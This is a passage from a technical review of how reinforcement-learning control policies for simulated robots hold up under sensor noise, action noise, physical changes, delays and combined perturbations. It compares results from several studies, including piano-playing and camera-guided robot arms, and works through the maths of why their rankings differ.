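Scores are lowest under observation noise in 11 of the 15 rows. They are lowest under action noise in the other four, which are PPO on Walker2d (845.5 against 966.2) and all three algorithms on HalfCheetah. Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the spreads that Zhao and colleagues report are standard deviations across the 12 seeds, Welch's test finds a significant difference between the two kinds of noise in nine rows. Observation noise is worse in eight of them, and action noise is worse in one, PPO on HalfCheetah (t = 4.0). After a Holm correction for 15 comparisons, one of the eight, DDPG on Hopper, is no longer significant. The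 difference for PPO on Walker2d is not significant even without the correction (t = 1.1).

Whether observation noise or action noise hurts PPO more depends on the task. PPO's score under observation noise is 36 per cent of its score under action noise on Inverted Pendulum and 44 per cent on Inverted Double Pendulum. The two scores are almost equal on Hopper, and on HalfCheetah the score under observation noise is a third higher.

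Zhao's 2020 thesis repeats the study with SAC added and some scores revised. Scores are now lowest under observation noise in 15 of 20 rows, and the exceptions are again PPO on Walker2d and every algorithm on HalfCheetah. In the 2019 table, observation and action noise both do more damage than either kind of physical change in every row, but in the thesis this no longer holds for DDPG and SAC on Inverted Pendulum. SAC, for example, scores 626 under action noise and 544 under transition noise. Some revisions are large, with DDPG's score under transition noise on the same task falling from 607 to 247, so small differences between rows are not very reliable.

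Zhao and colleagues also report that Walker2d policies are more sensitive to mass than to wind. They base this on heat maps of the return as the body's mass varies from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal and wind from −2 to 2, so the maps support the claim only for those ranges. The wind values have no unit, but if they are newtons, the strongest wind exerts a force about equal to the weight of a 200-gram object, whereas halving a robot's mass is a drastic change. The AUC table can't confirm the claim, because its parameter-shift scores combine all four physical parameters.

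No algorithm is the most robust in all 20 combinations of task and perturbation. PPO and TRPO each have the highest average score in nine, and DDPG has the highest in the other two, the noise tests on HalfCheetah. The choice of algorithm can also change which perturbation hurts more. On Walker2d, PPO scores lower with action noise than with observation noise, while TRPO and DDPG score lower with observation noise.

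### Five disturbance shapes on a cart-pole

Glossop and colleagues study only one task, balancing a pole while keeping the cart at the centre of its track. They compare PPO and SAC with two algorithms designed for robustness. Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trains the policy against a second agent that learns to destabilise it, and RAP does the same with a population of such adversaries. The policies train without the test disturbances. In testing, each disturbance alters the sensor readings, alters the force on the cart (an action disturbance) or applies an outside force to the pole (a dynamics disturbance).

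They raise each disturbance from a level at which most policies succeed to one at which all fail. The results depend on both the shape and the point of entry:

| Shape | Force on the pole | Force on the cart | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | roughly linear decline, low robustness | little loss | little loss |
| Step | large loss even from small steps | PPO almost unaffected up to 5 newtons, then failure | sudden failure |
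| Impulse | sudden failure | sudden failure, latest for PPO, SAC and RARL | almost no effect, even from very large impulses |
| Sawtooth | low robustness | PPO holds up best, SAC poorly | rapid fall to zero |
| Triangle | slightly worse than sawtooth | slightly worse than sawtooth | fall to zero at even smaller amplitudes |

Glossop and colleagues conclude that policies tolerate action disturbances best. This fairly summarises the results for steps and the two periodic waves, but not for every disturbance shape. The policies coped about equally well with white noise on sensors and on actions, and the order reverses for impulses.

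An impulse does more harm as a real push than as a false reading because the push immediately changes the velocities of the cart and pole. The policy then has to apply more force to remove the motion that remains after the push ends. A false reading that lasts two steps can cause only a few wrong commands, and the policy can start correcting their effects at the next correct reading.

Forces on the pole look especially harmful partly because they have more leverage. Near the upright position, a horizontal force at the pole's centre of mass gives it M/m times the angular acceleration that the same force on the cart would, where M is the mass of the cart and m that of the pole. For a uniform pole pushed at the tip, the ratio is

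2(M + m)/m − 1.

Glossop and colleagues describe the force as acting on the top of the pole in their main text and on its centre of mass in the supplement. With the nominal masses of 1.0 for the cart and 0.1 for the pole, one newton on the pole disturbs its balance 21 times as much as one newton on the cart if it acts on the top, and 10 times as much if it acts on the centre of mass.

The supplement shows how much this matters. It scores policies by their root-mean-square error, the typical distance from the target state, so lower is better. PPO's errors were:

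| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.215 |
| Action noise, σ = 1 newton | 0.197 |
| Action noise, σ = 3 newtons | 0.264 |
| Force on the pole, uniform within ±1 newton | 20.1 |
| Force on the pole, uniform within ±3 newtons | 25.5 |
| Pole length, pole mass and cart mass × 1.5 | 17.6 |

PPO barely responds to action noise of 3 newtons, the strongest in the table, but fails under a uniform random force on the pole within ±1 newton. That force has a standard deviation of 0.58 newtons, and a force on the pole disturbs its angle 10 times as much as the same amount of action noise. It is therefore equivalent to action noise of 5.8 newtons, almost twice the strongest tested. These tests don't establish that the policy rejects motor errors better than outside forces of equal effect.

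Error is also a poor measure of severity once a policy has lost control. In a separate set of runs, multiplying the pole's length and both masses by 1.5 gave PPO an error of 17.3, while multiplying them by 8 gave only 6.9. A pole eight times as long takes almost three times as long to fall, so the system probably strays less from its target in the same time, even though the policy isn't balancing the pole.

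The supplement adds a small four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) that must follow a circle with a radius of half a metre. Glossop and colleagues vary the drone's mass, the noise on its actions and an outside force, but not its sensor noise, so the results can't confirm how sensor noise ranks against action noise. Lighter drones were harder to control than heavier ones. When the team varied mass and action noise together, the policies sometimes did better with more noise. Noise can only help if the frozen policy's commands were not already the best for that drone.

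### Why a constant offset can be worse than noise

The clearest contrast in Glossop and colleagues' experiments is between steps and white noise. A step always acts in one direction, even when it has the same root-mean-square size as the noise.

If nothing corrects a body's motion, a constant unwanted acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared changes its speed by 0.5 metres per second after one second. If the acceleration instead takes a new random value at each of Walker2d's 125 steps per second, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the pushes mostly cancel. The typical change in speed over the same second is then 0.5/√125, or 0.045 metres per second, so the constant disturbance changes the speed about 11 times as much.

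A policy does correct errors, which reduces this advantage but usually doesn't remove it. A simple model of the error e from one step to the next is

eₜ₊₁ = ρ eₜ + dₜ,

where d is the disturbance and ρ is the share of the previous error left after the policy's correction. A constant disturbance of size d pushes the error towards d/(1 − ρ), where it stays. Independent noise with standard deviation d produces errors with a standard deviation of d/√(1 − ρ²). The ratio between the two is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)):

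| ρ | Error from constant d | Typical error from noise of size d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 d | 5.0 d | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 d | 2.3 d | 4.4 |
| 0 | d | d | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 d | 1.15 d | 0.6 |

A body with inertia changes little in 8 milliseconds, so ρ is normally close to 1 and the constant disturbance does much more harm than noise. If ρ is negative, the policy overcorrects, turning each error into a smaller one in the opposite direction, and noise does more harm than the constant disturbance.

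Motors also have limited force. If a motor can produce at most 10 newtons and has to oppose a constant 5, it has only 5 left to correct a fall in one direction. Performance can stay almost perfect until the remaining force is too small and then collapse, which would fit PPO's sudden drop beyond 5 newtons.

A constant sensor error makes the policy steer towards the wrong target. If the tilt reading is always 0.05 radians too high, a policy that keeps the reading at zero will hold the pole at a true lean of −0.05 radians. To hold it there, the cart must keep accelerating at about 0.05 × 9.81, or 0.49 metres per second squared, which moves it about a metre in two seconds.

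In practice, the policy also responds to the cart's position. If its command is a weighted sum of the readings, the cart can come to rest where the position term cancels the false tilt. If the policy reacts 20 times as strongly to a radian of tilt as to a metre of displacement, a false tilt of 0.05 radians leaves the cart 20 × 0.05 = 1 metre off centre. Glossop and colleagues describe this as having to adapt to a new baseline. White noise on the same sensor makes the cart jitter but causes no steady drift.

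Sawtooth and triangle waves that start from zero also add a constant bias and shift consecutive sensor readings in the same direction. This explains why policies that handled white noise on their sensors could fail under a wave whose root-mean-square size is smaller than its amplitude suggests.

Parameter shift does not always hurt more than transition noise. In Zhao and colleagues' results, agents score lower under parameter shift than under transition noise in nine of 15 rows and higher in six, and most of the differences are small. The one large difference is on the double pendulum, where TRPO scores 6,104 under parameter shift but only 3,024 under transition noise.

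Two features of their tests may explain this. First, they draw the parameters from a distribution centred on the nominal values, so a constant shift is mild in many episodes and may even make some easier than nominal, whereas a step of height A has no such mild episodes. Second, changes to a mass at every time step average out but also introduce a disturbance of their own, because a pole that becomes heavier in mid-swing while its speed stays the same suddenly gains kinetic energy.

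### Changed bodies and faulty sensors

In the Real-World RL Suite, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents on four tasks: swinging up a cart-pole and then balancing it, and walking with two-legged, four-legged and humanoid robots. For their test of frozen policies they used D4PG, a version of DDPG that estimates the whole distribution of returns rather than only the average. They trained it without disturbances and then varied one physical parameter at a time:

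| Robot | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole | pole length, pole mass, joint damping, slider damping |
| Two-legged walker | thigh length, torso length, joint damping, contact friction |
| Four-legged robot | shin length, torso density, joint damping, contact friction |
| Humanoid | joint damping, contact friction, head size |

Many of the changes made the policy fail completely. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues plot the return for each parameter but do not rank the parameters in their discussion. Their next experiment indirectly suggests which had the largest effect. For each robot, they used the plots to pick one parameter that they expected to change the best policy: pole length, thigh length, shin length and, for the humanoid, joint damping.

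Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole results agree about length. Nearly all of their policies were more sensitive to the length of the pole than to its mass. For a uniform pole of length L on a fixed pivot, leaning by a small angle θ, the angular acceleration is

3gθ / 2L.

The mass of a pole does not affect how fast it falls about a fixed pivot, because its weight and its inertia increase in the same proportion. On a moving cart, the pole's mass has some effect, but the effect is small when the pole is much lighter than the cart. Changing the pole's length changes how fast it falls and how strongly a given force on the cart turns it, so the policy's timing is wrong.

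This reasoning doesn't apply to every robot. A walking robot has to lift and accelerate its own body with motors of limited strength, so extra mass leaves it less spare torque. This is consistent with the strong effect of mass on Walker2d.

In the sensor-fault experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG and a second algorithm, DMPO, with the faults already present, and scored them on their last 100 training episodes. Both stuck and dropped sensors clearly reduced final performance. When faults were mild, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, although neither gives the policy new information.

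This is probably because an old reading is often close to the current one. Suppose a joint is at an angle of 1 radian and turning at 2 radians a second, and the policy acts every 8 milliseconds. If the sensor sticks for five steps, the stuck reading is wrong by 0.08 radians. If the reading drops to zero instead, the error is more than 1 radian. After 50 steps, the stuck reading is wrong by 0.8 radians and has lost most of its advantage over a zero reading.

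The suite's three fault levels also differ more than either of their settings does alone, because fault probability and duration rise together. The easy level has a fault probability of 0.01 per step and a duration of one step, the medium level 0.05 and five steps, and the hard level 0.1 and ten steps. Each sensor is therefore out about 1, 20 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively.

The team tested Gaussian noise on observations and actions in the same way, with standard deviations up to 2.3. They report that D4PG appears less sensitive to action noise than to most other disturbances, except on the humanoid. This resembles Glossop and colleagues' ranking, but this test measures how well an agent can learn despite action noise. Unlike a frozen policy, an agent that trains with noise can choose a slower or steadier gait, or learn to rely less on a bad sensor.

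In another experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added up to 100 extra inputs that contained only random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. On three of the four tasks, the agents still reached their best performance, though sometimes more slowly, because they had learned to ignore the useless inputs. Good performance after training with noise is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained in a simulator without noise would tolerate the same noise.

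### Why the rankings disagree

The three studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect a ranking:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Glossop and colleagues | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | sensor noise usually worst | action disturbances tolerated best | many changes to the body cause failure |
| Physical changes | drawn around nominal, all parameters together | forces on the pole, with length and masses in the supplement | one parameter at a time over a wide range |
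| Shape of noise | independent at each step | five shapes | independent at each step, or sensor faults lasting several steps |
| Training before noise tests | no noise | no noise | with the same noise |
| Tasks | two balancing, three moving | one balancing, plus a drone | one balancing, three walking |

Matching numbers on sensors and motors are not matching disturbances, and the policy itself helps to set the exchange rate. A sensor error affects the robot only through the commands it causes. For small errors, a policy that changes its command by k for each unit of a reading turns sensor noise of size σ into command noise of about kσ. With several independent readings, the total is

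σ × √(k₁² + k₂² + …).

Suppose a policy changes its torque command by 5 for each radian of tilt. Sensor noise with σ = 0.2 radians then adds noise with σ = 1.0 to the command, which equals the motor's full torque in one direction. This is five times as strong as action noise with σ = 0.2. If the policy changes its command by 0.1 for each radian per second of joint speed, noise with σ = 0.2 on the joint-speed sensor adds noise with σ = 0.02 to the command.

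This may explain the split in Zhao and colleagues' table. A balancing policy must react strongly to small tilts, so it amplifies errors in the tilt reading. HalfCheetah can fall without ending the episode, so its policy may not need to react as strongly. Differences in k could also explain why PPO and TRPO give opposite rankings on Walker2d. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the policies react, but a tester can by adding noise to recorded observations and calculating the standard deviation of the resulting commands.

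The disagreement over changes to the physics has more to do with which parameters each team varied. On Inverted Pendulum, Zhao and colleagues vary only the two masses, and PPO keeps about 94 per cent of the maximum return. When Glossop and colleagues increase the pole's length and both masses by 50 per cent, PPO fails. Much of PPO's apparent robustness in the first study may come from leaving the pole's length unchanged.

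The results also depend on how each team summarises a range. A normal distribution with a spread of 0.2 puts about two thirds of its draws within 0.2 of nominal, so an average over those draws includes many mild shifts. A sweep shows the return at each value, including the extremes. Zhao and colleagues' average score is much better for parameter shift than for sensor noise, yet their heat maps show the return on Walker2d falling rapidly as mass moves away from nominal.

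Some robots also tolerate perturbations better than others. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that their four-legged robot tolerated repeated commands better than the cart-pole or the two-legged walker, although it has more joints and sensors. They attribute this to its stability, since a robot on four legs is less likely to fall when a command is late or wrong. Their agents trained with the repeated commands, so the result doesn't measure transfer, but the physical argument also applies to frozen policies. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested a far wider set of 273 perturbation configurations and again found that the benefit of robust training varies with both the task and the source of the shift.

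## Delays, combined shifts and camera-guided robots

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Glossop and colleagues tested delays, so their rankings leave out a disturbance that affects every real robot. When Chen and colleagues made a simulated Hopper carry out each command one or two control steps late (8 or 16 milliseconds), its score fell by about two-thirds.

### Why a late correction overshoots

Suppose a robot hand is 10 millimetres from its target, and at every step the policy moves it by half the distance it measures. The hand's distance from the target, in millimetres, then depends on how old the measurement is:

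| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1-step delay | 10 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3-step delay | 10 | 0 | −10 | −12.5 | −5 | 7.5 | 15 |

With the three-step delay, the policy receives a distance reading of 10 millimetres for the first four steps, so it moves the hand 5 millimetres each time. The hand reaches the target at step 2 and is 10 millimetres past it by step 4. After that the swings grow, because each correction responds to an error that has since changed.

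In general, if the policy corrects a share k of the error it measured d steps ago, the error follows

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k eₜ₋d,

and it dies out only if k is positive and below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)). That limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two and 0.45 with three. Training without delay rewards quick corrections, and nothing in it keeps k below limits that apply only when there is a delay.

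Balancing is even harder because the error also grows by itself. If a lean grows by a factor a at every step, the policy must correct it by a proportion k greater than a − 1 to stop the fall. Delay lowers the upper limit on k, which narrows the range of corrections that work.

Delays at different points in the control loop add up. If readings arrive three steps late and commands take another three steps to reach the motors, the robot responds to a state six steps old. For a frozen policy without memory, a late reading has the same effect as an equally late command after the first few steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents with delays of up to 20 steps and found that both kinds reduced performance by similar amounts. Delaying the reward did much less harm, except on the humanoid, and would do no harm in a frozen-policy test.

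An agent can learn to compensate for a delay if it knows its recent commands, because it can then predict where they will have taken the robot. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe earlier work on a robot vehicle with slow brakes, in which researchers added recent history to the agent's observations for this purpose. Training without delays does not reward a policy for learning to compensate.

### Delay in walking robots

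Chen and colleagues attribute Hopper's large loss to its task, because a late command makes a balancing robot fall but may only slow an arm down. But if the robot's mass sits about a metre above the ground, its lean grows by only about 5 per cent during the 16-millisecond delay, even if nothing catches it. The loss more likely occurred because the policies' corrections were too strong or too precisely timed to work when late, and a gentler policy might have coped with the same delay.

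Chen and colleagues also delayed the commands of the Unitree G1 humanoid by 20 to 80 milliseconds, or one to four of its longer control steps, and counted how often it stayed upright for 20 seconds. The two policies with the highest returns kept it upright that long in only about a quarter of episodes. Their return scores came from five settings beyond the training range, only one of which was a delay, so a policy could score well overall and still fail often when commands arrived late. This is a reason to report delay separately when testing walking robots.

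### Several shifts at once on Hopper and Pusher

Chen and colleagues also built two compound tests, one on Hopper and one on Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. They ran each source of shift alone and then all of them together:

| Source | Hopper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | friction × 0.38 to 1.06; body mass × 0.81 to 1.17; motor strength × 0.84 to 1.14; pushes of 119 newtons | arm mass × 0.03 to 32; object mass × 0.11 to 3.8; joint damping × 0.02 to 1,800; motor strength × 0.18 to 5.7 |
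| Timing | commands one or two steps late | control periods longer by 2.5 to 20 milliseconds on average |
| Observations | none | noise of 0.125 times each reading's usual variation |
| Actions | noise with σ = 0.06 | none |
| Goal | unchanged | moved by 0.25 metres |

Chen and colleagues found that dynamics shifts lowered scores the most on both Hopper and Pusher. Delay had the second-largest effect on Hopper. On Pusher, moving the goal had the second-largest effect and lowered the score by about a quarter. With all the changes combined, both algorithms tested fell below half of their nominal scores.

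The Pusher ranges make that conclusion hard to accept as general. Joint damping varies by a factor of 90,000. Because the draws are log-uniform, about a quarter of episodes have more than 100 times the normal damping, enough that an arm with ordinary motors would barely move. If the draws are independent, only about one episode in 40 has both arm mass and joint damping within a factor of two of nominal. The sensor noise, by contrast, is an eighth of each reading's usual variation. A test with arm masses between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal and much stronger sensor noise could easily have reversed the order.

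Hopper's ranges are far narrower, and even milder than the G1 humanoid's training ranges. Each limit is the matching G1 limit raised to the power 0.6, so a friction range of 0.2 to 1.1 becomes 0.38 to 1.06. The result for dynamics is therefore more informative here, though the friction range makes the floor more slippery than normal in about 94 per cent of episodes.

On both tasks, "dynamics" also combines four disturbances, while every other source has one. Both algorithms aim at robustness to bad observations, so it is unsurprising that something else hurt them more. ATLA-SA-PPO trains a policy with memory against an opponent that falsifies its observations. RORL learns from a fixed dataset and penalises policies whose actions change sharply when a reading changes slightly. When Chen and colleagues tested each source separately on Hopper, a version of SAC trained with varied physics did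 best on dynamics and on late commands.

### Nine mild difficulties in the Real-World RL Suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues looked for disturbances mild enough that their agents still came close to the best score with any one of them, then combined them all. At the easy level, observations and actions are each three steps late, rewards are ten steps late, and both sensors and actions carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Sensors occasionally stick or drop out for one step, one body parameter varies, and ten useless random inputs join the observations. The medium and hard levels raise the observation and action delays to six and nine steps, strengthen everything else, and hold every command for two or three steps.

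The average returns for the two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, were:

| Robot | Algorithm | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Two-legged walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
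| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| | DMPO | 788 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Under the easy combination, D4PG lost 21 per cent of its return on the four-legged robot, 44 per cent on the cart-pole, 48 per cent on the walker and 89 per cent on the humanoid. The more stable robots again tended to lose less. The hard level adds little information because most agents have little return left to lose by then, and the four-legged robot's apparent improvement from 268 to 281 is far smaller than the standard deviations, which exceed 120.

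As in most of the suite's experiments, the agents trained with the difficulties present, so the scores don't measure how well a frozen policy would perform under them. Nor do the scores prove that the difficulties make one another worse. If nine settings each lowered the score by 5 per cent and their effects added up, the total loss would be 45 per cent, which is close to what the cart-pole and the walker lost. The humanoid's result is stronger evidence that the difficulties compound, because each setting would have to lower its score by about 10 per cent to explain the loss by addition. The two delays do interact by design, since a three-step observation delay and a three-step action delay make a six-step delay. The easy combination therefore contains a delay above the easy level.

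### Testing whether the damage exceeds the sum

To find out whether two perturbations A and B interact, a tester needs four conditions: neither, A alone, B alone and both. With R for the mean return in each, the interaction is

I = R_A + R_B − R_0 − R_AB.

A positive value means that the two shifts together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier hopper example, a heavy body and weak motors each lower the score by 200 points but together lower it by 2,400, so I is 2,000.

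The test only works if the combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. In Chen and colleagues' Hopper results, late commands alone reduced the score by about two-thirds and the dynamics shifts reduced it by more, so the separate losses add up to well over 100 per cent. No combined loss could have exceeded that sum by a useful margin. A tester should choose severities at which each perturbation alone reduces the score by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

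Whether two perturbations appear to interact can also depend on how "no interaction" is defined. Suppose a policy keeps 70 per cent of its return under perturbation A and 60 per cent under B. If the losses add, it should keep 30 per cent under both. If each perturbation removes a fixed share of what is left, it should keep 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. A result of 36 per cent is better than the first prediction and worse than the second. The tester has to choose a definition before looking at the results, and the additive one is the natural choice when the question is whether the combined loss differs from the sum of the separate losses.

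Because I combines four averages, it is noisier than any of them. With the earlier planning values for five training seeds and 20 episodes, each average has a standard error of 237, and the standard error of I would be about 475 if the four conditions used different policies. If the same five policies are run in all four conditions, and each policy's advantage over the others is the same in every condition, those advantages cancel and the standard error of I falls to about 160.

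Six perturbations have 64 on-off combinations, which is often too many to test. A smaller design uses 14 conditions: the nominal task, each perturbation alone, all six together, and all six with one removed at a time. If removing the delay from the full mixture raises return by much more than adding the delay alone to the nominal task lowers it, the delay is interacting with something else in the mixture. An engineer can also use the runs with one perturbation removed to see which single repair would help the robot most.

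### Robot hands at a piano

Xu and colleagues tested PPO on OmniPiano, the piano-playing benchmark, using a two-handed *Clair de Lune* and a three-handed *Für Elise*. Errors in the actions and in the hands' starting positions hurt performance most. Dynamics shifts, such as changes in gravity and fingertip friction, were generally among the least harmful.

The ranges largely explain the order here, too. Gravity changed by at most 1.5 metres per second squared, about 15 per cent of its normal value. A hand's starting position could be off by up to 50 millimetres in one direction and 20 in another. A white piano key is a little over 20 millimetres wide, so an error of 50 millimetres along the keyboard would put a hand more than two keys out of place. An error of that size matters more in piano playing than in walking, since a robot that starts 50 millimetres to the left can usually walk just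 as well.

Xu and colleagues also added disturbances to the three-handed task cumulatively, in this order: observation noise, reward noise, action noise, changes in gravity and errors in hand position. PPO's performance fell as more were added. This design can't show how much each disturbance contributes, because the drop at each stage depends on the disturbances already present, and the two most harmful, action noise and errors in hand position, were added third and fifth.

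Xu and colleagues' most useful result is that the measured effect of noise can depend heavily on the score used. In a four-handed task with two learning agents, adding observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 hardly changed the reward but lowered the F1 score from about 0.29 to 0.15. The F1 score combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that were pressed. The reward also includes points for moving the fingertips close to their keys, so a policy can collect much of it while missing the notes. A tester who had recorded only the reward would have concluded that the agents were robust to this noise. The agents appear to have trained with the noise as well, as in the paper's other robustness experiments, so a policy trained without noise and then frozen might lose more.

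### Policies that see through cameras

All the policies discussed so far receive joint angles, positions and speeds directly. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot motion. Developers usually train such a model on recorded demonstrations, and sometimes train it further with reinforcement learning. A tester can freeze its weights and perturb its inputs as with any other policy, but using images also means it can fail in new ways.

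Chen and colleagues further trained π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy's inputs are three camera streams and 14 joint readings. Its score fell to 0.95 of nominal under the largest gravity shift and to 0.33 under the largest blur. The blur changed the images by 13 per cent, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely lowered the score.

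How much an image changes is therefore a poor measure of a shift's severity. Changing the brightness leaves the edges of the battery and its slot in place, whereas blur removes the fine detail that the policy probably needs to line them up. Chen and colleagues class blur as a semantic shift, along with moved goals and changed colours, and conclude that semantic shifts affect this policy more than physical ones.

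The gravity result may also be misleading, because the score measures how closely the arms' joints follow a recorded demonstration. If stronger gravity made the battery slip from the gripper but the arms moved as before, the score would stay high. The score could also be too low for a policy that completed the task with different movements. The figures cover only one model on one task, and gravity and blur have separate severity scales.

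Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, measured task success instead. They tested ten camera-guided policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and altered the images from both of the robot's viewpoints. Averaged over the ten policies, the success rates were:

| Change to the images | Average success |
|---|---|
| Shifted sideways or vertically | 31% |
| Rotated | 59% |
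| Colours altered | 79% |
| Patches erased | 86% |
| Partly covered | 87% |

Every policy did worst with shifted images. This agrees with the brightness result, since a shift moves every object in the image, whereas changing the colours or hiding part of the scene leaves the visible objects in the right place. If the shift is the same in every frame, it acts like the constant sensor bias that made Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole policies steer towards the wrong point, and the arm reaches for a spot beside the object.

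Noise in the commands also did serious damage, which grew more than in proportion to the noise level. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger policies, succeeded 87 per cent of the time at a noise level of 0.1, 52 per cent at 0.2 and 21 per cent at 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the return that a policy can lose to such errors. For observation errors of size ε and action noise of size σ in each of n dimensions, two of the terms in the limit are

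λε + σ√n,

where λ measures how sharply the policy's actions respond to small changes in what it observes. The first term is the exchange rate between sensor and command errors seen earlier on the walking robots. Two further terms cover the errors of the initial policy and the changes made during training. A common factor multiplies the whole sum and can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If small differences grow by 5 per cent per step, that factor exceeds 100 after 100 steps. The limit is then far too loose to predict an actual loss, and the fact that its terms add does not mean that real losses do.

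The same experiments give a direct check on whether they do, because Zhang and colleagues also tested image rotation and action noise of 0.1 together. The additive prediction needs each policy's success rate without any perturbation. A cautious substitute is its best score under any of the image changes, since its unperturbed score should be at least that high. This makes the prediction an upper limit:

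| Policy | Rotation alone | Noise alone | Both, if losses add | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 41.6 | 53.6 | at most 19.7 | 10.8 |
| π0 | 49.5 | 77.5 | at most 38.7 | 45.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 75.1 | 87.4 | at most 66.1 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 79.0 | 84.7 | at most 68.1 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 82.6 | 88.5 | at most 74.2 | 78.7 |

For four of the five policies, image rotation and noise together lowered the success rate by less than the sum of their separate effects. RIPT-VLA did almost as well with both as with rotation alone. One plausible reason is that an episode that fails because of the rotation can't fail again because of the noise. OpenVLA, the weakest of the five, may be an exception. Its combined drop exceeds the sum only if its success rate without either disturbance is below 84.4 per cent.

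## Telling poor generalisation from a harder task

Suppose a wheeled robot earns one point for each metre it travels in ten seconds and has a top speed of 2 metres a second. A worn motor lowers the top speed to 1.5, so no policy can earn more than 15 points. A policy whose return drops from 20 to 15 is still doing as well as any policy could. If its return drops to 9, the motor accounts for five of the lost points and the policy's driving for the other six. Neither retention nor AUC separates these two causes.

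Noise causes the same difficulty, because a noisy sensor hides information that no policy can fully recover. A perturbation can also make a task easier, which can hide poor generalisation. Suppose a policy earns 20 points both before and after the motor is made stronger, while a policy well adapted to the stronger motor would earn 25. The first policy's score hasn't dropped, but it is five points lower than it could be.

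### Splitting the drop in two

To separate the causes, a tester can train a reference policy directly on the perturbed environment and use its return to split the drop:

total drop = (R_nominal − R_reference) + (R_reference − R_tested).

R_nominal is the tested policy's return in the nominal environment, and R_tested is its return in the perturbed one. R_reference is the reference policy's return in the perturbed environment. The first bracket estimates how much harder the task has become, and the second estimates the loss from poor generalisation.

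Zhao and colleagues published the numbers needed to do this for Walker2d. As well as training PPO without noise, they trained it under each kind of perturbation at severity 0.2, then tested both sets of policies at that severity:

| Perturbation | R_nominal | R_reference | R_tested | Total drop | Harder task | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,723.9 | 3,036.1 | 2,522.2 | 1,201.7 | 687.8 | 513.9 |
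| Action noise | 3,678.8 | 3,044.0 | 2,096.3 | 1,582.5 | 634.8 | 947.7 |
| Transition noise | 3,756.3 | 3,225.4 | 3,133.5 | 622.8 | 530.9 | 91.9 |
| Parameter shift | 3,725.1 | 2,985.2 | 3,228.7 | 496.4 | 739.9 | −243.5 |

Action noise lowers the return by 381 points more than observation noise, but the estimated drop due to the harder task is about the same for both. On these averages, walking with imprecise motors is no harder than walking with imprecise sensors, and the extra drop arises because policies trained without noise generalise worse to action noise.

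But the uncertainty is large. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the 12 training seeds, the 95 per cent intervals for the last column are 514 ± 495 for observation noise, 948 ± 464 for action noise, 92 ± 388 for transition noise and −244 ± 380 for parameter shift. Only the first two intervals exclude zero, which fits Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that training with noise helped against observation and action noise but had no clear benefit for the other two. The difference between the generalisation losses for observation and action noise could be due to chance.

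Zhao and colleagues also tested the same policies at severity 0.4, twice the level used in training. Under action noise, the noise-trained policies had returns of 1,951.5 and those trained without noise 919.7. A policy trained at 0.2 isn't a proper reference for 0.4, but its return shows that at least this much is achievable. By this estimate, at least 1,032 of the 2,759 points lost to action noise were avoidable.

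### When the reference policy is the weaker one

The −243.5 for parameter shift reflects a higher average return for the tested policy, which had never met any variation, than for the reference, which had trained on the distribution of physics used in the test. Either this difference is due to chance or training did not find the best policy for that distribution, so the negative value doesn't show better-than-perfect generalisation. The reference also did worse in the nominal environment (3,417.9 against 3,725.1), which suggests that it had learned less well overall.

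A reference policy therefore gives only a lower bound on the best achievable return. The loss from poor generalisation is at least R_reference − R_tested, and the loss from the harder task is at most R_nominal − R_reference. When the tested policy beats the reference, its own return is the better bound. For parameter shift, the 496-point loss could come entirely from the harder task or entirely from poor generalisation.

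Better policies probably existed. Zhao and colleagues also trained a variant of PPO in the nominal environment with a bonus for keeping its actions random. On Walker2d, its AUC under parameter shift was 3,272, compared with 2,233 for PPO trained on varied physics and 2,114 for ordinary PPO.

A tester should also measure the reference after training has finished. During training with observation noise, Zhao and colleagues' policies averaged 1,424.0, less than half the 3,036.1 they got when tested in the same noise. Part of the difference probably comes from exploration, since a learning agent tries random actions. Using 1,424.0 as the reference would have changed the generalisation loss from +514 to −1,098.

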